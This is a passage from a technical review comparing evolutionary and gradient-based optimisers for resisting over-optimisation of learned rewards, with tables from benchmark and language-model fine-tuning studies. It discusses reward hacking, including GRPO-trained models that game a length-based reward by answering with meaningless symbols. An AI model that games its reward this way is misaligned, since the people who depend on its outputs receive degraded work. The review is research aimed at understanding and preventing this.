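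CMA-ES clearly beats gradient ascent on Ant and architecture search. The two tie on TF Bind 10, and CMA-ES does worse on the other five tasks, though only slightly on TF Bind 8. CMA-ES fails to match the best design in the data on three tasks, and gradient ascent on four.

Gradient ascent clearly over-optimises on Ant. The search starts from the 128 best designs in the data, one of which scores 0.565. After 200 steps up the network's gradient, the best of the 128 scores only 0.293.

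The gap on architecture search is weaker evidence. Gradient ascent scored exactly 0.433 in every run, for both the best and the median design. This suggests that it returned copies of a single architecture or failed for some technical reason. CMA-ES did make progress, finding classifiers with an average accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 63.8% for the best one in the data.

### The best of 128 designs and the typical design

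Keeping the best of 128 designs favours methods whose results vary widely. If only one design in 50 is good, a batch of 128 still contains a good one 92% of the time. Developers of language models usually cannot check 128 trained policies against the gold reward, so the median design is closer to their situation. An appendix to *Design-Bench* gives medians for seven tasks, and *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the median for Hopper.

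| Task | CMA-ES | Gradient ascent | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.537 | 0.609 | 0.462 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.484 | 0.474 | 0.475 |
| ChEMBL | −1.763 | −1.772 | −1.805 |
| Architecture search | 0.591 | 0.433 | −1.895 |
| Superconductor | 0.379 | 0.476 | 0.463 |
| Ant | −0.045 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| D'Kitty | 0.684 | 0.509 | 0.356 |
| Hopper | −0.033 | 0.092 | −0.064 |

On both four-legged robot tasks, the winner changes when the methods are compared by their median design instead of their best. On Ant, the median CMA-ES design is worse than the worst design in the full dataset, even though the best of 128 averages 1.214. That average varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.732. CMA-ES therefore seems to have over-optimised on Ant as well, though it also produced a few excellent designs. By the median, CMA-ES and gradient ascent each beat the best design in the data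 on three tasks and fall short on five.

The data may have helped CMA-ES on these two robot tasks, because the researchers generated both datasets by running CMA-ES on the true objective. Even so, CMA-ES's best design on D'Kitty scored below gradient ascent's.

The amount of optimisation also differs between the methods. Gradient ascent takes 200 steps from good known designs, while CMA-ES samples from a distribution with an initial step size of 0.5. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent could do well with a hand-picked number of steps, but its results soon got worse with more steps. The published tables give the evaluator's scores but not the network's, so readers can't compare the methods at equal proxy reward.

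Gradient ascent also depends on scaling. The researchers converted the design variables and the scores to z-scores, and without this step gradient ascent's result on Hopper was 1.4 times worse. CMA-ES does not need the scores rescaled, but the scale of the design variables affects it too, at least until it has adapted the shape of its search distribution.

### Ranking or the missing gradient?

CMA-ES differs from gradient ascent both in ranking the scores and in not differentiating the network. Avoiding the derivative can help by itself. Suppose the gold reward is −x² and the network has learned

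proxy = −x² + 0.1·sin(50x)

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.1, but its slope reaches 5, while the slope of −x² at x = 2 is only 4 in magnitude. Gradient ascent with small steps from x = 2 therefore stops on a nearby bump, where the gold reward is still about −4. CMA-ES with a step size of 0.5 compares points that are further apart. It correctly ranks x = 1.5, where the gold reward is −2.25, above x = 2, because the ripple is too small to reverse their order. An evolution strategy that uses raw scores would also pass over the ripple, so this advantage comes from the distance between samples, not from ranking.

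*3D View Optimization for Improving Image Aesthetics* (2024) compares CMA-ES with the gradient-based optimiser Adam for choosing camera views that score highly on a learned aesthetic model. Adam hardly changed the pictures, apparently because it got stuck in local optima, while CMA-ES changed the view considerably and reached much higher scores. But those scores came from the same model that both methods were optimising against, so the result shows that CMA-ES can optimise a proxy harder than a gradient method, which is a drawback if the proxy is unreliable.

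In high dimensions, gradient ascent can exploit errors that barely affect the scores of random samples. Suppose the network wrongly adds 0.1 points per unit for each of 5,000 irrelevant variables. Moving every variable by 0.1 along the gradient raises the score by 50 points, while a random move of the same length typically changes it by only about 0.7. CMA-ES would therefore need many more steps to exploit the error. It would be just as slow to find a real improvement spread over 5,000 variables, which may be why it trails on Hopper.

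REINFORCE helps separate the two explanations, because it uses the size of the scores but not the network's derivative. If avoiding the derivative were all that mattered, REINFORCE should do as well as CMA-ES. CMA-ES beats it on six of the eight tasks, both by the best design and by the median, although some of the margins are small. On Ant, CMA-ES finds a better top design but has a worse median. These results are modest evidence in favour of ranking, but CMA-ES also adapts the size and shape of its search distribution, and REINFORCE used a group of networks instead of one.

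*Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) compares CMA-ES with Adam for tuning a language model's numerical prompt on a small set of labelled examples. On the development data, Adam did slightly worse than CMA-ES on one task and better on another, but its average over seven test sets was lower. This could mean that CMA-ES overfitted less, but the experiment involved no reward model and did not test the effect of ranking separately.

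### Repairing the learned model

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues kept gradient ascent and changed the network. Their conservative objective models learn to give lower scores to the designs that an optimiser is likely to exploit. During training, the algorithm takes designs from the data, improves their predicted scores by 50 steps of gradient ascent, and adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

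loss = ½ × average squared error on the data + α × (average prediction for the optimised designs − average prediction for the designs in the data)

The penalty lowers predictions for the optimised designs and raises them for known ones. A larger α makes the predictions more conservative, and if α is too large, the search cannot move away from the data. Unlike a monotone transformation, the penalty can change the order of two designs, so it can correct errors that ranking alone would not.

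A simpler fix is to train five networks and maximise either their average prediction or their lowest. Under the second option, a design scores well only if all five predictions are high. The table gives averages over seven tasks, five of which are also in the eight-task benchmark.

| Method | Average for the best of 128 designs | Average for the median design |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on one network | 0.750 | 0.464 |
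| CMA-ES | 0.674 | 0.311 |
| REINFORCE | 0.541 | 0.395 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest of five predictions | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Gradient ascent on the average of five predictions | 0.852 | 0.528 |
| Gradient ascent on a conservative model | 0.985 | 0.590 |

Improving the network helped more than replacing the optimiser. The conservative model beat the best known design on all seven tasks, including Ant, where it raised gradient ascent's result from 0.293 to 0.944. Part of its lead may come from taking 50 steps at the end instead of 200, but its results were more stable than plain gradient ascent's when the search ran longer.

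Whether CMA-ES or plain gradient ascent scores higher depends on which tasks are included. On one of the seven tasks, designing a fluorescent protein, CMA-ES scored 0.054 and gradient ascent 0.864. On the other six, CMA-ES has the higher average for the best design, 0.78 to 0.73. It also leads on the eight tasks of the 2022 benchmark, 0.71 to 0.64. On those eight tasks, too, the conservative model and both five-network methods have higher averages than CMA-ES or gradient ascent.

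Other researchers have also repaired the model and kept gradient ascent. In *RoMA*, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) trained the network so that its predictions change smoothly, then adjusted it again around each design before the next step. On an earlier version of the benchmark, their method was best on four of six tasks and second on the other two. In *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2022) trained the network to represent optimised designs and known designs similarly. The further a design lies from the data, the closer its predicted score falls to the dataset's average, so moving there does little to raise the score.

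A developer could run CMA-ES on a repaired model too. But conservative training uses gradient ascent to find overrated designs, so it might miss some that CMA-ES would find.

### Image generators tuned against learned rewards

*Calibri* (Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues, 2026) used CMA-ES to tune 216 scaling factors in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The objective was PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The paper compares the result with a version trained on the same score using Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO for image generators. The table also gives two other learned scores, HPSv3 for human preference and Q-Align for image quality, and a measure of how much the images vary. All three models use the same amount of computation per image.

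| Model | PickScore (optimised) | HPSv3 | Q-Align | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.04 | 9.50 | 4.51 | 0.25 |
| CMA-ES | 23.13 | 12.47 | 4.91 | 0.20 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.76 | 12.51 | 4.91 | 0.15 |

Flow-GRPO raised PickScore further than CMA-ES did, but the extra gain brought almost no improvement in the other two scores, and its images varied less. The apparent advantage for CMA-ES is uncertain because Flow-GRPO adjusted 18.78 million parameters, about 87,000 times as many as CMA-ES, and an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint with a PickScore of 23.13 might have done just as well.

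Tokhchukov and colleagues also ran CMA-ES and Flow-GRPO on the same small set of scaling factors in another generator, FLUX. CMA-ES raised the reward much more efficiently, although Flow-GRPO used default settings that may not suit so few parameters. The comparison measures the speed of optimisation, not its effect on a separate gold reward.

With CMA-ES as the optimiser throughout, the choice of reward model made a large difference. Tuning FLUX on HPSv3 improved all four learned scores. Tuning it on ImageReward raised the ImageReward score only from 1.15 to 1.17 and lowered HPSv3 from 11.41 to 11.06, along with PickScore and Q-Align. The tuned models used half as many sampling steps as the original, which may explain part of the decline. But tuning on HPSv3 with the same number of steps raised the ImageReward score to 1.24, so ImageReward was a poor training signal even for improving its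 own score.

The gains on HPSv3 were also reflected in human preferences. In a study with 200 participants, people preferred the tuned FLUX model's images in 52% of comparisons and the original's in 41%. However, Tokhchukov and colleagues warn that current reward models often fail to detect extra limbs and distorted fingers.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers more favourable evidence for evolutionary search. It compares methods for recovering a hidden concept from an image generator by searching for a short sequence of tokens that a learned encoder matches to a set of images. Gradient-based methods led when each method could test only 100 candidates. With a larger budget, a genetic algorithm reached the highest encoder score, and its tokens more often described the images instead of only matching the encoder. A variant that altered token indices instead of their numerical embeddings did worse,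 so avoiding gradients was not enough to produce the gain. Genetic algorithms also do not necessarily select by rank.

Gradient methods also differ in their results. *PEO* (2025) uses gradients to adjust the prompt's numerical encoding and improve image quality. Plain gradient descent diverged and produced corrupted images, while Adam did not. Plain gradient descent also reached a lower learned aesthetic score, so it failed to optimise the proxy rather than over-optimising it. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) modifies the gradient before each step, and its images stayed realistic with four different learned rewards. Neither method ranks candidates, so comparing CMA-ES with a single gradient method cannot show whether ranking is necessary to resist over-optimisation.

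### Comparing optimisers at equal damage

*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* provides a better-matched comparison of the two methods. A robot learns to carry objects higher and is tested on eight tasks outside the training set. With 256 parameters, CMA-ES raised the carrying height by 5.78 units (about 22 millimetres each), but success on the other tasks fell from 96% to 24%. GRPO, the gradient method, gained 2.93 units, and success fell to 54%.

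CMA-ES had changed the robot's behaviour more, so the researchers scaled back each trained update until success on the other tasks was 75%. The table shows the remaining gain in height.

| Trainable parameters | CMA-ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 96 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 1.37 | 1.78 |
| 256 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 384 | 0.86 | 1.97 |

CMA-ES did better with up to 96 parameters, and GRPO did better with 128 or more. According to the researchers, this is because ranking random changes gives less information about useful directions as the number of parameters grows, so the search also drifts in directions that have little to do with the goal. This drift can damage other abilities even if the reward is accurate.

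The experiment used a hand-written reward formula, so it does not test errors in a learned reward model. Each setting also had only one training run, and CMA-ES used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many attempts at the task as GRPO. Still, scaling back the updates would also be useful in tests on learned rewards, because it shows whether an optimiser causes less damage for the same gain or merely changes the policy less.

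### Evaluators without a useful gradient

Evolutionary search can also exploit evaluators that gradient ascent cannot. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gives the same output over whole regions of its input and jumps between them. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow. Loshchilov and colleagues used rank-based evolution strategies, which needed only the classifier's outputs, to attack a random forest and found it surprisingly vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it.

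When the reward comes from a program, a simulator or a language model behind an interface that hides its gradients, input-gradient ascent cannot exploit the evaluator's mistakes, but CMA-ES and policy gradients still can.

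## Evolution strategies used to fine-tune language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to answer with meaningless symbols, while those trained with their evolution strategy never did. This is the result most often cited as evidence that evolutionary methods resist reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward). But their method does not rank the candidates, and the reward was a simple formula instead of a learned model.

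### An evolution strategy without ranks

To tune all the weights of a language model, Qiu and colleagues do without CMA-ES's covariance matrix and sample from a round cloud of fixed size. Each step adds random noise to the current weights θ to make N variants of the model, then measures each variant's reward:

R_k = R(θ + σ·ε_k), where ε_k contains a standard normal draw for every weight

The method converts the rewards to z-scores, Z_1 to Z_N, and moves the weights:

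θ ← θ + α × (Z_1·ε_1 + … + Z_N·ε_N) / N

The constant σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the length of the step. Qiu and colleagues use 30 variants per step and usually set α to half of σ. Unlike in CMA-ES, a variant with a below-average reward pushes the weights away from that variant. Other evolution strategies often replace the rewards with ranks before computing the update. Qiu and colleagues use no ranks, to keep the algorithm simple, but mention them as a possible improvement.

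A run of 1,000 steps tests only 30,000 variants, even for a model with 7 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may be enough because fine-tuning depends on far fewer directions than a model has weights.

### The conciseness experiment

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, with a reward that depends only on length in characters:

reward = −|length of response − length of shortest correct answer|

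The two training prompts were "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the answer "8", and a question about whether penguins can fly, with the answer "No". The reward does not depend on whether the response is correct, so any single character earns the maximum reward on the first prompt.

They tested the trained models on eight other short questions, with 20 responses to each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward across four runs of 1,000 steps for each setting. A reward of 1 means a perfect length, and 0 means a length 2,000 characters off.

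| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
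| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

Qiu and colleagues excluded runs that produced meaningless symbols when they calculated the averages. The first two rows therefore describe only the GRPO runs whose output stayed sensible, and readers cannot compare the hacked runs with the evolution strategy at equal reward.

The evolution strategy was more consistent than GRPO and reached a similar reward with less KL divergence, even without a penalty. This is a practical advantage, because a developer using GRPO must first find a suitable penalty. But a small penalty was enough to stop GRPO's visible hacking. With a penalty of 0.0167, GRPO reached a higher reward than the evolution strategy with σ = 0.001, but with nearly six times the KL divergence.

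The test also did not push the evolution strategy very far. A reward of 0.889 means that responses were on average about 222 characters too long or too short. A model that answered every test question with a single symbol would score 0.999. The researchers ran the evolution strategy 12 times, at three noise levels, and saw no hacking. If hacking occurred independently in 20% of runs, all 12 would still show none about 7% of the time.

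GRPO's results also depend heavily on how researchers set it up. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must build a sum from given numbers, Qiu and colleagues reported at most 14.8% accuracy for GRPO with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against 37.3% for the evolution strategy. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy with another implementation of GRPO and got 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues then revised their paper to add baselines from the library Abdi's team had used, and the evolution strategy still outperformed them. The conciseness comparison could be just as sensitive to GRPO's setup.

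### Why ranking cannot explain the result

Both methods convert rewards to z-scores. GRPO does this separately for each prompt, while the evolution strategy does it for each variant's overall reward. The comparison therefore doesn't test the effect of replacing z-scores with ranks. The methods differ in almost every other way, including whether they vary the weights or the outputs.

Ranking also has nothing to correct in this reward, because under the length rule no response can score higher than one of perfect length. The answers "%" and "8" to "3 + 5 =" get the same score, so they would also tie under ranking.

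Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to comparing updates based on the order of rewards with updates based on their size. They used evolution strategies with a reward based on the number of correct answers and only two candidates per step, which makes z-scores equivalent to ranks. Training with z-scores collapsed or made the model worse, while training without normalisation improved it on both GSM8K and the question-classification dataset TREC.

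One explanation is that normalisation makes a lead of one correct answer, which may be luck, count as much as a lead of twenty. Another is that updates are smaller without normalisation. The reward was also accurate, so discarding the size of the gaps between scores could not correct any reward-model errors.

Z-scores can also help. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an evolution strategy earned more training reward with z-scores than with raw rewards.

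### Averaging the reward over nearby models

Qiu and colleagues explain their result by what the evolution strategy optimises. GRPO looks for a single model with a high reward. An evolution strategy looks for a point in weight space whose surroundings have a high average reward. If F(θ) is the reward of a model with weights θ, the smoothed objective is

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σ·ε) over random noise ε

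and its gradient is

gradient of F_σ = (1/σ) × average of F(θ + σ·ε)·ε

The update rule estimates the right-hand side from 30 samples, using z-scores instead of raw rewards. If an exploit works only for very precise weights, most of the noisy variants lose it, so it adds little to the average.

A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the reward has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, so that at distance x from the centre it equals h × exp(−x²/(2w²)). Averaging over the noise lowers the top of the peak to

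h × w / √(w² + σ²)

The table applies this to three peaks that are far apart.

| Peak | Height | Width | Smoothed height, σ = 0.02 | Smoothed height, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good solution | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Narrow exploit | 3 | 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| Broad exploit | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.68 |

With little noise, both exploits are worth about three times as much as the good solution. The narrow exploit is worth the same as the good solution at a σ of about 0.3, and less at σ = 0.5.

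The noise in the experiments was much smaller, but a language model has many weights, and the reductions from smoothing in each direction multiply. If an exploit is ten times as wide as the noise in each of 1,000 independent directions, smoothing leaves only 0.7% of its height. Smoothing would equally reduce the height of a good solution that depends on equally precise weights.

The broad exploit keeps most of its reward because smoothing lowers narrow peaks more than wide ones, whether the behaviour is good or bad. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, one commenter accepts that smoothing favours wider peaks but doubts that reward hacking is generally the more brittle strategy. For example, if a reward model scores long answers too highly, a policy that pads all its answers will probably still do so after a small random change to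 its weights.

A very tall exploit can also survive smoothing. If the narrow exploit had a height of 10, its smoothed height at σ = 0.5 would be 1.96, again more than the good solution's. Normalising or ranking the rewards limits how far a single variant that finds such an exploit can move the model's weights towards it. With 30 variants, that variant's z-score can be as high as 5.4, while evenly spaced rank weights of the same overall size would give it about 1.7. A method could use both smoothing, to reduce the effect of narrow exploits, and ranking, to limit the influence of extreme rewards.

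CMA-ES benefits less reliably from smoothing than the strategy of Qiu and colleagues, which keeps σ fixed. CMA-ES tends to reduce σ near a peak, so it averages over a smaller and smaller region and can move towards a narrow exploit that the early noise had smoothed out.

Qiu and colleagues say there is still no direct evidence for the related hypothesis that smoothing makes the reward landscape easier to search. They cite a 2018 experiment by Lehman and colleagues on a network with nearly 167,000 parameters, in which an evolution strategy found solutions that withstood random changes to the weights better than those found by a finite-difference gradient method. This supports the idea that evolution strategies tend to find wide peaks, but the experiment did not involve a learned reward.

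A direct test would reduce σ until hacking appeared. Qiu and colleagues tried σ = 0.0005, the weakest smoothing of the three settings, and saw no hacking. But they also halved α whenever they halved σ, so those runs also took the shortest steps.

Their second explanation concerns how each method chooses tokens during training. GRPO samples every token at random, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance and, if the symbol earns a high reward, make it more likely. Their evolution strategy always picks the most likely token, so it can reward the symbol only if a change to the weights makes the symbol the most likely token. The conciseness experiment cannot separate this explanation from smoothing.

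### CMA-ES on learned reward models

*ESSA* does use ranks, because its optimiser is CMA-ES. In the paper's first version, Korotyshova and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems with checkable answers, explicitly to avoid the complications of learned rewards. Later versions added two experiments with learned reward models, both comparing CMA-ES with GRPO. GRPO trained low-rank adapters in full, while CMA-ES tuned only the strengths of the directions in them.

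The more informative experiment used Mistral-7B, trained on a dataset about helpfulness and safety. CMA-ES reached a higher proxy reward than GRPO. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training reward, then compared the two policies' answers to new prompts. It preferred each policy in 12% of cases and called the other 76% ties.

CMA-ES reached a higher proxy reward, but this judge did not rate its answers as better. This counts slightly against the claim that CMA-ES resists over-optimisation better, because if it did, the higher reward should have come with better answers. The evidence is weak because most comparisons were ties. The policies were also compared only once, after training, so either could have been better earlier.

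The other experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, with the reward model ArmoRM. Both methods raised the proxy reward. The researchers also measured how the policies had changed:

| Measure | Before | After CMA-ES | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | – | +19% | +15% |
| Entropy (randomness of the output) | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of two-word sequences that differ | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
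| Relative change in the adapters' weights | – | 2.403 | 4.233 |

CMA-ES stayed closer to the starting policy on every measure except length. Longer answers are a common sign of reward hacking, but an increase of 15% or 19% could also reflect more helpful answers. The smaller changes on the other measures may be unrelated to ranking, since CMA-ES adjusted far fewer parameters.

In their mathematics experiments, Korotyshova and colleagues separated the optimiser from the choice of parameters by running several gradient-free methods on the same adapter strengths. The plain evolution strategy in the table selects candidates by rank, while augmented random search (ARS) weights each direction by the difference in reward between two opposite steps.

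| Optimiser | What it uses | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Ranks | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Plain evolution strategy | Ranks | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| ARS | Size of rewards | 88.4% | 75.4% |

ARS scored between the two rank-based methods on one test and above both on the other, so ranking made no consistent difference to accuracy. GRPO restricted to the same adapter strengths scored substantially lower on MATH-500 than these three methods. Repeating these runs with a learned reward model and a separate judge would test over-optimisation much better than comparing CMA-ES with GRPO on full adapters.

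The other 2026 papers on evolution strategies for language models discussed here used rewards based on checkable answers. None of them compares ranks with z-scores within the same evolution strategy on a learned reward. The closest test is still GOPO, which replaced z-scores with ranks in a policy gradient.

### A thousand times further from the starting weights

Even with an accurate reward, an evolution strategy can damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown puzzles and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO.

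This resembles over-optimisation, because further training did harm without improving the target score, but the cause seems to be different. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. It changed most of the weights, while about 95% of them hardly changed under GRPO.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have little effect on the reward, so the z-scores are unrelated to the noise in those directions. For each weight, the update is then α/N times a sum of N random terms. The squares of the z-scores always add up to N, so the squared update averages α²/N. Over d weights and T steps, this gives

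expected squared distance = α² × d × T / N

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The table shows the formula's predictions for these values and 4 billion weights.

| Tasks completed | Predicted distance | Distance, evolution strategy | Distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
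| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction does not use the rewards. If Hoy and colleagues had replaced them with random numbers, the model would have moved almost exactly as far. Rank weights have a fixed spread too, so a rank-based strategy would also keep drifting at the same rate after the reward had levelled off. If the method subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the steps would shrink as the variants' rewards became more alike.

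After the four tasks, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, scores rose 2.2 percentage points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 under GRPO. The evolution strategy caused much more forgetting with 300 steps per task than with 100.

These experiments also suggest that the low KL divergence in the conciseness test may not extend to prompts unlike those used in training. Qiu and colleagues measured it on short questions similar to the training prompts. Hoy and colleagues likewise found a slightly lower divergence for the evolution strategy when they trained and tested on Countdown, at 0.21 nats against 0.38 for GRPO. But after training on mathematics, the divergence on chemistry questions was 0.62 nats for the evolution strategy and 0.01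 for GRPO. They conclude that "the KL advantage of ES is not universal".

### Replies to the forgetting results

*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the damage is permanent. Three of its five authors also worked on the original paper by Qiu and colleagues. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% over the first 300 steps, then returned to its original level by the end of training. They describe this as drift instead of forgetting. A random walk could produce both the loss and the recovery, but a developer cannot count on training to end when accuracy happens to be high.

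They also found that GRPO can cause forgetting. After GRPO training on the logic task ProofWriter, the model did considerably worse on other tasks, mainly GSM8K. Across all their settings, however, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for the evolution strategy and +0.3 for GRPO.

The random-walk formula suggests a remedy, because the squared distance is inversely proportional to the population size. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this on Countdown, with three runs per setting:

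| Variants per step | Change on Countdown | Average change on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

Larger populations removed nearly all the average loss without reducing the gain on Countdown, but 256 variants required more than eight times as much computation per step as 30. The researchers' alternative, anchored weight decay, needs less computation and pulls the weights back towards their starting values during training. They report that it protects earlier abilities about as well as a large population does. It acts on the weights, not the rewards, so it would work with ranks or z-scores.

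Ba and colleagues question whether large weight changes cause forgetting. In four models, the evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but performance on other tasks mostly held up. When they undid the weight changes, starting with the smallest, accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until few changes were left. This fits the random-walk account, in which most of the movement has little effect on the task.

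A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on GSM8K with each method, then tested on five other tasks. On average, the chance that at least one of 32 responses was correct rose by 2.2 percentage points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.6 under GRPO. The accuracy of a single response rose by 1.5 points under the evolution strategy and 2.3 under GRPO. GRPO also scored higher on GSM8K itself, at 84.7% compared with 81.6%. The evolution strategy may have kept more variety in the model's answers partly because it had optimised less.

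Ba and colleagues attribute the losses that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a small training set. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on only 200 examples and removed most of the loss by enlarging the population. This suggests that noise in the updates is a major cause, at least on Countdown.

The distance also grows with the number of parameters tuned, which helps explain why CMA-ES changed the adapters less than GRPO did in the HelpSteer2 experiment. By the formula, a strategy that tunes 1,800 parameters instead of 4 billion, with the same α, N and number of steps, drifts about 1/1,500 as far. Developers can therefore reduce drift by tuning fewer parameters, whether or not they rank the rewards.
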